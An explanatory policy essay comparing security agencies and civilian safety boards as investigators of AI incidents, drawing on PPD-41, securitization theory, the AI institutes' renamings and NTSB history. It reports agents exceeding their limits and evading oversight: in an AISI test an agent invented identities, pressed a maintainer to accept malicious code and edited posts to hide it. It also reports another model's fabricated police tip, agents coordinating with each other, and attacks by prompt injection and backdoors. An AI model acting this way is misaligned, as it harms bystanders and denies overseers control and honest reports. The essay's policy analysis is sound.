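# Who investigates AI incidents: security agencies or civilian review bodies

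## What an AI incident is and who can be put in charge of it

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or does something its operator or the law doesn't allow. After a serious incident, somebody has to contain the damage, find out what happened and decide what to do next. Governments have not settled who should do this. One option is a security agency, meaning a military, intelligence or national-security police body. Another is a civilian review body, modeled on the boards that investigate plane crashes. A third is a civilian regulator, which can usually also impose penalties.

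AI agents made the choice a practical one in 2026. These are programs built around a language model that use tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents in training or under test, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half affected somebody outside the company. The executive suspects the true figure is above 80, but that is a personal tally by someone whose company sells security.

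In a hypothetical case of the common type, a company tests how well its new agent finds software weaknesses by running it inside a supposedly sealed copy of a network. Someone has left an internet connection open, and the agent uses it to log into a server belonging to a firm in another country that has nothing to do with the test.

The engineers who built the test will probably see a product failure, since their setup leaked and their agent strayed from its task. A prosecutor in the other country may see a crime, because software entered a computer without permission, although criminal law usually requires intent and it is hard to say which person had it. The firm's security staff see a breach, and on the first night they cannot tell it from the work of a foreign intelligence service. If the server belongs to a ministry, the incident is also a diplomatic matter between two governments. All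 of these descriptions are accurate, and each suggests a different investigator.

### Three jobs that get in each other's way

An AI incident creates three jobs, whoever handles it. Incident response means stopping the harm, securing systems and restoring service, usually within hours or days. A safety investigation looks for causes in order to prevent a repeat, and doesn't determine guilt or liability. An accountability investigation is a criminal, regulatory or disciplinary inquiry into who broke a rule and what should happen to them. Problems arise because all three draw on the same logs and witnesses.

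Responders and investigators first conflict over speed. A responder wants to switch the agent off, cancel stolen passwords and rebuild the affected machines quickly, while an investigator wants everything left as it was. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA (the US standards institute, signals-intelligence agency and civilian cyber defence agency), covers both needs. According to the lawyer Frances Green's summary in the National Law Review, companies should preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), intermediate checkpoints, network logs and actions the system rejected. They should also shut down affected runs automatically and rebuild compromised environments.

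The order in which a company does these things matters more than it would with ordinary software. In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports the workshop's finding that an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions, which can make an incident difficult for investigators to reproduce. If the responders wipe the evidence, rerunning the agent may not bring it back. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that participants also warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. A company that leaves the shutdown to software therefore has to decide in advance what the software will save.

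The jobs also differ in how much secrecy they require. Police generally withhold evidence until a trial, and intelligence services may never release it, to protect their sources. But a safety investigation is of little use to other operators unless they can read its findings. Publishing findings is harder when they draw on AI records, because prompts and outputs often contain private or commercial data. According to MeriTalk, the workshop identified a tension between keeping those records for investigators and protecting the data in them.

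Who investigates also affects how candid witnesses are. An engineer who thinks her account may end up in an indictment will give it through a lawyer, if she gives it at all. Safety investigators can offer limited-use protection, a legal promise that information handed over after an incident will not be used against the party that gave it, or will be used only in stated ways. A prosecutor who wants the same interview has good reason to dislike that promise. Companies have legal reasons to be guarded too. Green observes that the October guidance does not address legal privilege, the rule that shields certain communications with lawyers from disclosure, and she recommends that companies put incident investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. She also expects the new definitions to shape what litigants can demand in court. Her advice is sound for a client, but it means the frankest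 account of what went wrong may be the hardest for outsiders to get.

### Control incidents and near-misses

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA contains the US government's first definitions of such events. (The guidance calls AI "super intelligence" or SI, the US administration's official term since autumn 2026.) It defines a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or maintain human oversight. An occurrence counts whether it happens in development, testing or ordinary use, and whether or not it affects an outside party. A near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

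An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. When an agent obeys commands that an attacker has hidden in a web page, a trick known as prompt injection, the three agencies treat its actions as instructed. They treat the actions of a model with a planted backdoor the same way. The Mitiga executive criticizes this in TechRadar as a blind spot, and the distinction does make little difference to a victim.

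It also makes the case hard to assign. On the first day, nobody knows whether the agent strayed by itself or followed a hidden command. Finding out is part of the investigation and could take weeks, but governments want to classify the incident at the start because the classification helps determine who investigates.

A footnote in the guidance distinguishes control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, from the cybersecurity incidents that US law already defines, in which a system or information is the target. One event can be both. In the made-up case above, the testing company has a control incident and the foreign firm has a cybersecurity incident. But many control incidents would involve no hacking. NIST, NSA and CISA mention agents that move physical machinery, contact outsiders or make financial transactions without authorisation. A case that Anthropic disclosed seems to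 fit. One of its models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, and according to TechRadar the tip went undetected for 72 days. An agency that watches for intrusions would have no particular reason to notice a false tip.

Control incidents are a narrower category than AI incidents. At the May workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed a simpler split on behalf of NIST in *AI Incident Management*, between attacks on AI and harm caused by AI. The second group includes criminals using a model to help build a weapon, chatbots encouraging a user's delusions, and errors in high-stakes settings. Few of these are control incidents, because either a human gave the instruction or no agent overstepped a limit.

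A control incident is also a milder category than "loss of control", a phrase that *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses for situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. A control incident doesn't have to involve an actual or potential catastrophe, so investigators can study small failures before a large one occurs.

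### Who could do the work

Military and intelligence agencies and civilian cyber agencies are the obvious candidates for incident response. A body like the NSA has technical staff and classified intelligence on foreign states, which helps when it is unclear whether an AI agent or an enemy did the damage. It has much less practice explaining itself to the public. A civilian cyber agency such as CISA helps victims repair their systems and warns others who may be exposed.

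Police forces and regulators hold people and companies to account. Police can search premises and make arrests, but they need a suspect and a crime. They also do other work, such as the FBI's 90-day campaign that began on 30 November 2026, in which all 55 of its field offices help organisations defend themselves, as described in Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks*. A regulator such as the European Commission's AI Office can act against a company without proving a crime. Parliamentary inquiries also provide accountability, in a looser sense. They can question ministers and executives in public, which hardly any other body can do, but their members are politicians who seldom have the expertise to read an agent's logs.

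Safety investigation has the fewest established institutions. The standard example is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which looks for the causes of transport accidents and recommends changes but does not fine or prosecute anyone. People have wanted a similar body for computer incidents for some time. *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes a workshop the centre ran in spring 2021 on building an investigative body for cyber incidents on the NTSB model. AI also has private evaluators, which are companies or non-profits that test models. They tend to know the technology better than most officials do, but without legal powers they see only what the AI company agrees to show them.

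Being civilian and being independent are separate properties, so sorting this list into security agencies and independent civilians would conflate them. A body is civilian if it sits outside the military and the intelligence services. It is independent of a particular party if that party cannot steer it or punish it for its findings, so calling a body independent means little without naming the party. For example, an evaluator paid by an AI company may be fully independent of the government.

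CISA is a civilian agency but is not independent of the administration. It belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, and its leadership answers through the secretary to the president. When Axios' *Trump administration drops first cybersecurity strategy of second term* (2026) appeared in March, the department had just moved CISA's acting director to another job, and the agency had lost at least a third of its staff and much of its budget. In November the White House exempted CISA from hiring limits, and EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring* reports more than 200 new staff in critical roles, with over 400 more to come. The same announcement put the government's cyber policy and operations teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, both of which serve the president. That month senators were still questioning the president's nominee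 to run CISA about proposed cuts to its budget and staff, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

The new hiring may well make CISA better at helping victims, but it does little to make the agency a suitable investigator. The White House can shrink or enlarge CISA from one year to the next, so CISA is badly placed to report that White House policy contributed to an accident.

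### How the United States divides a major cyber incident

The United States already has a scheme for dividing up this kind of work, and it would cover an AI agent that breaks into a computer. The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016), usually known as PPD-41, defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of systems or information. The definition doesn't require an attacker, and the preamble mentions malfunction and human error alongside malicious activity. An incident is "significant" if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. Because the list includes foreign relations, a technically trivial intrusion could qualify because of who owns the server.

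For significant incidents the directive divides the federal effort into three concurrent lines of work:

| Line of work | What it involves | Lead agency under PPD-41 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat response | Collecting evidence, identifying who is responsible, disrupting them | Justice Department, through the FBI and a joint task force |
| Asset response | Helping victims protect and repair systems, finding others at risk | Department of Homeland Security, through its cyber centre |
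| Intelligence support | Building a picture of the threat and sharing it | Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), through its cyber threat centre |

Government Technology's *Presidential Policy Directive PPD 41 United States Cyber Incident Coordination* reproduces an official message that compares a cyber incident to arson, with asset responders as the firefighters and threat responders as the police. The White House explained that the FBI got the police role because there is often at least a possibility that a foreign state is involved in a significant incident. Managing the effects on the victim's own business is another task, and the government typically stays out of it when the victim is a private company. A coordination group brings the lead agencies together, but each agency keeps control of its own people.

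Some of the names have changed since. CISA leads asset response in its *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft for public comment. The draft makes an exception for the security services' own networks. US Cyber Command leads both asset and threat response on defence networks, and an intelligence security centre does the same on intelligence networks. If agencies cannot agree how severe an incident is, the National Security Council decides. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of ODNI, moved to dissolve some of its offices, including the cyber threat centre. According to 6abc's *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%*, other parts of ODNI were to absorb the centre's functions.

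Asset response is incident response, and threat response leads towards accountability, but none of the scheme's lines of work covers the third job, safety investigation. After a significant incident, the 2024 draft requires a report within 30 days on how well the coordination group performed. For broader lessons, the draft refers to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a separate panel with government and private members.

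A control incident also fits the scheme awkwardly because threat response is meant to find and disrupt a threat actor, and in a control incident, by definition, no adversary gave the order. The investigation leads back to the company that was running the agent. That company may have broken a rule or only been careless, but either way it holds most of the evidence. PPD-41 provides roles for the victim and for the agencies pursuing a culprit, but not for a company that caused the incident by accident and whose help everyone needs.

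### Six questions to ask of any investigation

An investigator's formal title turns out to be a poor guide to how it will behave. These questions get closer:

1. Who leads? When several agencies want the same evidence, one of them may have investigative priority, the right to lead and to control that evidence.
2. Who can compel evidence? The weights and logs usually sit with the AI company, and a body without legal powers depends on its goodwill.
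3. Who is independent of whom? The parties to check are the company, the government of the day and any agency whose own conduct is in question.
4. How fast does it work? Containment may take hours and an explanation of causes many months, so a single deadline rarely suits both.
5. What does it publish? A full report, a summary and a classified briefing allow very different people to learn from the event.
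6. What protects those who report? This covers the company that owns up to a near-miss as well as the employee who contradicts the company's account.

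## How calling an incident a security matter changes who handles it

Political scientists have a theory, called securitization, of how the words officials choose for an event can change who takes charge of it. To securitize an issue is to present it as a threat to survival and win acceptance for emergency measures outside ordinary politics. Ole Wæver set out the idea in a 1995 essay, and he, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed it into a full theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Their approach is called the Copenhagen School, after the city where they worked.

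### How an issue becomes a security issue

The three scholars kept the old idea that security concerns survival. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that they changed the object of study from the threats themselves to how people come to treat something as a threat. This can happen well away from the military, and their book also covers environmental, economic, societal and political threats.

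Securitization starts when a speaker, usually a leader or senior official, claims that something valued, such as a state, an economy or a way of life, will not survive unless somebody acts at once. Buzan and his co-authors call this claim a securitizing move because at that stage it is only an attempt. According to an essay in E-International Relations, the audience decides whether the move succeeds. If the audience agrees, the speaker can do things that the rules normally forbid, such as spending without a vote or keeping evidence from a court.

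The theory borrows from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that people can do things by saying something. Someone who says "I promise" has made a promise. Similarly, a minister who says "this is an attack on the nation" is describing an event and also asking for powers. The Copenhagen School studies what the statement allows her to do and leaves aside whether it is accurate.

Desecuritization means that officials stop treating an issue as an emergency and return it to ordinary bargaining, where people can dispute the facts, negotiate compensation and change the rules. The Copenhagen School generally prefers this outcome because, according to another essay in E-International Relations, its members see security as a failure to deal with an issue through normal politics.

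### One incident, described twice

Suppose an American software company is testing an agent that schedules freight. It asks the agent to clear a backlog in a simulated port, but someone has left the password to a real port's booking system in the test files. Over six hours, the agent reassigns the berths of 40 real ships. A cargo of medicine arrives two days late and the port loses $3 million, but nobody is hurt. Some of the agent's traffic passes through a rented server abroad that a hostile intelligence service has used before. This is all anyone knows on the first morning of the investigation.

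If a White House official says that a foreign power may have used AI to attack an American port, it becomes easy to call the incident significant under PPD-41, the 2016 directive on cyber incidents, and the FBI then leads the search for a culprit. What the government knows about the rented server involved comes from intelligence sources, so analysts classify it. Soon they classify anything that discusses it, including much of the work on the AI agent's logs, and the port's engineers can no longer read the analysis of their own system. Because an attacker might strike again, officials feel they have a day or two to decide on a response, which is less time than it takes to read the logs properly. They consider remedies suited to an enemy: sanctions, indictments, and perhaps a counter-attack on the server.

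The port authority could instead say that a supplier's test went wrong. The incident would then involve the port, the supplier, their insurers and whichever regulator covers the port. The logs would be commercial records, which the supplier could hand over under a confidentiality agreement. The only thing that would have to be done this week is changing the password. The likely remedies would be compensation, a delay to the product and a rule against keeping live passwords in test files. Other ports could read about both the incident and the remedies.

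Acting on either description could be a serious mistake. If a foreign service planted instructions for the agent, accepting the port's version gives that service weeks to hide the evidence. If nobody did, accepting the White House's version could lead to sanctions on a country over a password stored in the wrong folder, and the one finding that would help other ports might stay secret. The second mistake is probably harder to reverse. A regulator who finds signs of sabotage can call the FBI the same afternoon, while a government that has publicly accused another state has to admit an error before it can change course.

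The words have this effect only because laws and orders already attach consequences to them. For example, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order of 2 June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, expressly including people who employ AI agents to get at data for a criminal or unlawful purpose. The freight company employed an agent that entered a system without permission, though nobody at the company wanted it to. Under the port's description this was carelessness, but a prosecutor who starts from the White House's description has at least a reason to investigate.

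### What critics of the theory say

Thierry Balzacq, one of the theory's best-known critics, thinks the Copenhagen School pays too little attention to audiences. According to E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security*, the School assumes that people are receptive and simply accept or reject what a speaker tells them. Balzacq treats securitization more like persuasion, which depends on who is listening, what they already fear and how much power the speaker has. This matters for AI incidents because the deciding audience may be tiny. In the port case, it could be a few National Security Council staff deciding how severe the incident is, and they would react differently to the official's claim a week after a real attack on another port.

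Didier Bigo and other scholars, often called the Paris School, object that security is largely the product of routine work by professionals, who keep watchlists, run databases and compete for budgets, and that dramatic speeches matter less. If they are right, who handles an incident can be settled before anyone calls it a security matter. An agency that already monitors the networks sees the incident first and describes it in the terms it uses for everything else, without anyone having to persuade an audience to put it in charge. More careful language would then be unlikely to produce better choices, because the government made the choice when it decided who would do the monitoring.

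Rita Floyd accepts much of the theory but rejects its general preference for ordinary politics. In *The Morality of Security* (2019) she argues that securitization can be just if the threat to survival is real, the thing under threat deserves protection, and the response is sincere, proportionate and reasonably likely to work. The port incident fails her first condition, because late medicine and a $3 million loss do not threaten a country's survival. An agent that was copying itself between data centres and shutting down power stations could well meet that condition, and inviting public comments would clearly be the wrong first step in handling it.

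Floyd's conditions are hard to apply to an AI incident because they depend on facts that only an investigation can establish. Officials can still use emergency powers to stop the harm, since they don't need to know who caused it to contain it. Her theory also covers when securitization should end, which may be more useful here than the conditions for starting it. A government could let a security agency contain an incident for, say, 72 hours, and require it to show evidence of an adversary before keeping the logs any longer.

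### AI as a threat to a nation or to everyone

Research that applies the theory to AI has so far mostly studied policy documents. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) collected official texts from the EU, the US and China dated 2023 to 2025 and measured how much more often pairs of words appear near each other than chance would predict. They used a window of 15 words, counting fused phrases as single words, and a scale on which zero means no association and one means the words always appear together. The word most strongly associated with "safety" was "health" in the EU texts (0.52), "robustness" in the American ones (0.38) and "stability" in the Chinese ones (0.24). They conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary for different things, and that each responds to alarm about AI with the kind of administration it already had: product certification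 in the EU, sector-by-sector risk management in the US and the maintenance of social order in China.

That fits the Paris School's objection fairly well. But word counts can't show whether anybody was persuaded, or which agency gets the logs after an incident. The American texts also include President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which his successor revoked, so the study provides little evidence about US policy in 2026. Chinese uses a single word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so the British decision to replace "safety" with "security" in an institute's name would be hard to translate.

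*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, describes AI as a possible existential threat to humanity and argues that states have an international obligation to regulate it. In principle, this framing favours sharing evidence, because every government needs to know about a fault that endangers everyone. Nathan Alexander Sears's 2023 dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, examines why this rarely happens. It studies earlier threats to humanity as a whole and finds that great powers tend to fall back on national security and prepare for threats from one another instead. If AI follows this pattern, governments will want to hide incident reports from their rivals, even when those reports would warn the world of a shared danger.

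All of this assumes that people bargain with each other about AI. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024) considers bargaining with AI systems themselves. If a capable AI has goals that conflict with ours, can own nothing, and can be switched off or retrained whenever people like, then each side does best by attacking first, whatever the other does. The paper proposes giving such systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, so that both sides have something to lose from a fight. The main objection is that this works only while the AI gains from trading with people and courts can hold it to its promises. A system powerful enough to endanger humanity may need neither the trade nor the courts, and by then it would also own property. The proposal may be worth having ready, but it offers little help in investigating an agent that strayed while doing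 the task its operator had set.

### Britain and the United States rename their institutes

Both countries set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models, and both have since dropped "safety" from the name. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the British institute's new name, the AI Security Institute (AISI), at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. He told the chair of the Commons science committee that the name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025).

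The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the AI Security Institute would run a new criminal misuse team with the Home Office. According to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, the institute would also work with the defence ministry's laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and the wider national security community, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, warned in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that a whole range of harms might go unaddressed.

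Kyle also insisted that the institute's work "won't change", as quoted in TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, told The Independent that the focus had been on security from the start. They have a point, since the institute stayed in the science department and nobody suspended a law or claimed an emergency power. By the Copenhagen School's definition, this was hardly a securitization. But AISI would have less reason than before to look into cases at the edge of its remit, such as an AI system wrongly cutting off thousands of people's benefits because of their nationality.

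The American institute went the other way, at least in its language. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security," he said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which is close to a textbook attempt at desecuritization. Yet most of the tasks in the same statement concern national security: testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, looking for backdoors in foreign systems, and working with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. CAISI also kept testing models. By May 2026 it had expanded its agreements with companies, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Later that month NIST, which houses CAISI, also dropped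 "safety" from the name of its consortium of outside organisations and directed the group towards innovation and adoption, The National (2026) reported.

The 2026 name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), follows from the September order that made "super intelligence" the official term for AI. The order gives the new term the same legal meaning as the old one, as Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* shows by quoting both. The remit on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page matches the 2025 one almost word for word, with SI in place of AI. Both versions have the centre lead "unclassified evaluations" but don't assign it any incidents to investigate.

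The executive order of 2 June 2026, issued between the two renamings, mattered more than either. It created a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of AI models and assigned it to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", while the Commerce Department, speaking for NIST, is only consulted. The process is voluntary for companies, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing system. CISA might have balanced the NSA's influence, but it was short of staff and, as the Brennan Center noted, had no Senate-confirmed leader.

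A week later the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the order took effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who reviews models and how much the public sees. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials asking them to let the centre keep publishing where possible. He argued for openness on security grounds, saying that American developers had learned which products to avoid from CAISI's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). A security framing can therefore support either secrecy or publication, depending on whether the speaker thinks rivals or the domestic audience would learn more from the reports.

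The centre published again on 17 July, when NIST (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. The instruction, whatever it was, therefore didn't stop all publication. But a security agency would object least to a report on a rival country's model, so this release doesn't show that the centre could have published a damaging finding about an American one.

The names are poor evidence of who controls what. Britain put "security" in the name of its body and kept publishing, while the US chose "innovation" and gave part of the testing to an intelligence agency. The Paris School would predict roughly this. American legislators have considered another name: a House Science Committee (2026) text dated 22 June would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" at NIST by law. That legal footing would probably do more for the centre than any of its names.

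### When the government's tester has the incident

In August 2026 AISI had to report on an incident in its own testing. Its staff had been testing seven models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent hunts for a protected piece of data. On the morning of 28 July the security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff shut down every run within an hour of the alert. They then reviewed all 122 runs and found that 10 of them included a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

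In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused. Another agent left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but admitted that several cases came close to causing it.

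Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, well above the overall rate of 10 in 122. Its rate shouldn't be applied to ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, and some of the prompts wrongly led agents to believe that they couldn't solve the task within its limits. The runs also weren't independent, since some agents reused what others had left.

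AISI contained the incident, investigated the causes and wrote the public account. The account is fairly candid, admitting that AISI had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved and had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. But AISI also calls itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" and presents the episode as the sort of behaviour it exists to uncover. An outside investigator might have been less generous about a government body whose test agents spent up to three days bothering strangers before anyone noticed. Press coverage such as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* spread the findings but took its figures from AISI's report.

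AISI said it intended to get an outside view from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. METR's staff can read an agent's logs, and they don't answer to a British minister. But they would be there at AISI's invitation, and in August the two organisations were still discussing what the review would cover. AISI was also investigating with Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models had taken the actions. The Commons science committee can ask a minister in public why the internet connection was open, but it would struggle to check the answer against the logs. It could reasonably ask for METR's full findings, including anything AISI would prefer to leave out.

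## Aircraft accidents: when the safety board leads and when the FBI does

AISI had to investigate an incident that its own tests had caused. American law has tried to prevent this kind of conflict of interest in aviation for about fifty years. Congress set up the NTSB in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation, which also included the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that writes the safety rules and runs air traffic control. Representative James Oberstar, who had worked for the congressman in charge of the arrangement, said it was clear within six months that the department would appear to be investigating itself (Congressional Record, *National Transportation Safety Board Amendments Act of 1999*, 1999). The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 cut the NTSB's ties to the department from 1975.

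The president nominates and the Senate confirms the NTSB's five board members, no more than three of whom may belong to the same political party. This structure protects the board from the FAA's influence better than from the White House's. Retirements, other departures and a federal hiring freeze reduced the NTSB's staff from 445 in fiscal year 2024 to 412 by June 2025, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025).

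### How an NTSB investigation works

After a major accident, a senior investigator leads a "Go Team" to the site. The team includes specialists in fields such as engines, aircraft structure, air traffic control, weather and human performance, and one board member comes along as spokesperson. Each specialist heads a working group, which may stay several weeks before moving on to an engine maker's plant or an airline's training base.

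Many people in these groups don't work for the NTSB. The NTSB invites organisations with useful expertise, such as the airline, the manufacturers and the pilots' union, to join the fact-finding under what it calls the party system. The FAA is a party by law. The NTSB's *The Party System* explains that all party members report to the NTSB and that nobody in a legal or litigation role may take part. The parties check the factual reports for accuracy but have no role in the analysis. They can submit their own view of the cause, which goes into the docket, a public file that also holds the factual reports.

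The arrangement lets an agency of about 400 people respond to more than 1,300 new accidents a year. It also means that companies with a stake in the outcome supply much of the expertise. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* (2007) reported that some experts wanted the NTSB to rely more on government laboratories and universities. The parties' conflicting interests provide some protection. A manufacturer may prefer to blame the pilots, but the pilots' union also takes part in the investigation and will look for a fault in the aircraft.

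When cooperation fails, the NTSB can subpoena witnesses and records, and it can sue in federal court to enforce its authority over aircraft accidents. Its regulations give it first right to the wreckage. It can also hold public hearings, where witnesses testify under oath and only NTSB staff, board members and the parties may question them.

The staff then draft a report, and for major accidents the five board members vote in public on the probable cause. Other agencies may not take part in that decision. Federal law bars the use of the NTSB's report as evidence in a civil suit for damages. This rule protects the NTSB's conclusions more than it protects witnesses, because litigants can generally use the investigators' factual reports and the rule doesn't cover criminal trials.

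The NTSB took an average of 19.1 months to produce the major aviation reports it issued between 2016 and 2020, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *National Transportation Safety Board Reauthorization* (2022). If a report takes more than two years, the NTSB now has to explain the delay to Congress.

The reports usually lead to safety recommendations, which the NTSB cannot enforce. It had issued 15,555 of them by September 2024. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *National Transportation Safety Board Amendments* (2000) reported that recipients had implemented more than 82 percent of the board's recommendations. That is a good record for a body that can only persuade, although the figure counts a cheap change to a manual the same as an expensive change to a fleet.

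### TWA Flight 800

On 17 July 1996 a Boeing 747 bound for Paris exploded shortly after leaving New York and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 230 people on board. Most of the wreckage lay on the sea floor, about 100 feet down, so investigators had little to examine at first. It was reasonable to suspect a bomb or missile. Terrorists had attacked the World Trade Center in 1993 and Oklahoma City in 1995, and Ramzi Yousef was on trial for plotting to destroy American airliners. Ten days after the crash, a bomb exploded at the Atlanta Olympics.

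The FBI opened a criminal investigation into the crash of TWA Flight 800 alongside the NTSB's. The law already gave the NTSB priority, but the FBI had far more people and soon controlled much of the evidence. It ran security at the hangar in Calverton, New York, where investigators examined the recovered wreckage. Michael Marx, a former NTSB metallurgist, described working there at a 1999 hearing, published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Administrative Oversight of the Investigation of TWA Flight 800* (2000). Metallurgists normally take many photographs and work from them afterwards, but the FBI banned cameras, so its own photographer had to take every picture. The FBI also developed the film, and as Marx understood it, the prints could not leave the hangar.

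The FBI also conducted most of the early witness interviews. Its agents were looking for evidence of a crime, and they wrote summaries instead of verbatim transcripts. The NTSB had to rely largely on these summaries when it analysed what hundreds of people had seen in the sky.

Marx thought sabotage was a sensible theory at first. But by the autumn of 1996, most of the wreckage was in the hangar and showed no bomb or missile damage, and he thought it was unreasonable to keep pushing the idea. The FBI didn't close its investigation until November 1997, when it announced that it had found no evidence of a crime.

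The most serious dispute was over a January 1997 report in which the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) attributed the crash of TWA Flight 800 to a mechanical failure. Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the hearing, accused the FBI of suppressing the report because defence lawyers could have used it if the case went to trial. James Kallstrom, who had led the FBI's investigation, called the charge "a bald-faced lie" in The American Spectator's *The Ongoing Dissent Over TWA 800*. The FBI produced a draft letter from Kallstrom to the NTSB's chairman that mentioned enclosing the report, but it was unsigned and the NTSB had no record of receiving it.

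The GAO, Congress's investigative agency, found that the NTSB had only an unofficial copy of the report, which it got from the ATF. Because the NTSB couldn't cite that copy in public, it couldn't use the report to press the FAA to act faster. This finding supports Grassley's claim about what happened to the report, but it doesn't establish why it happened.

Grassley called the FBI's leadership in the case "a disaster", and most of his witnesses were critics. The FBI considered its investigation a model for the future. It had a decent argument for taking control early, because if a bomb had destroyed the aircraft, a defence lawyer would have asked why employees of the airline and the manufacturer had been handling the evidence. That argument is much weaker for the last year of the investigation, after the wreckage had provided evidence against a bomb.

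In August 2000 the NTSB ruled out a missile or sabotage as the cause of the Flight 800 crash. It found that fuel vapour in the centre wing tank had exploded. It couldn't be certain what ignited the vapour, but its head of aviation safety said the most likely cause involved electrical wiring, according to CBS News' *Probe Rules Out Flight 800 Sabotage*. The NTSB also found that the aircraft's wiring was typical for its age and that its maintenance met accepted industry practice. A prosecutor would see little to pursue in those findings, but they were alarming for a safety investigator because they meant that other old aircraft were probably in the same condition.

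The NTSB recommended action on explosive fuel vapour in December 1996, while the FBI was still looking for a culprit. The FAA didn't issue a rule requiring airlines to reduce that vapour until 2008.

### When priority moves to the FBI

In 1999 the NTSB asked Congress to confirm that it had priority in every accident under its jurisdiction, even when someone had destroyed the aircraft on purpose. It cited TWA 800, where nobody knew at first what kind of event they were investigating. It argued that without a clear rule, compromises with criminal investigators could depend on the personalities involved. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *National Transportation Safety Board Amendments Act of 1999* (1999) records this request and the narrower deal that the committee negotiated with the NTSB and the FBI to replace it.

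TWA 800 was one of several reasons for the change. The Senate committee also complained that criminal investigations had impeded the NTSB's work on the ValuJet and Fine Air crashes and on a rail-crossing accident in Indiana. In some cases, courts had ordered the NTSB not to test critical components. The new rule became law on 1 November 2000.

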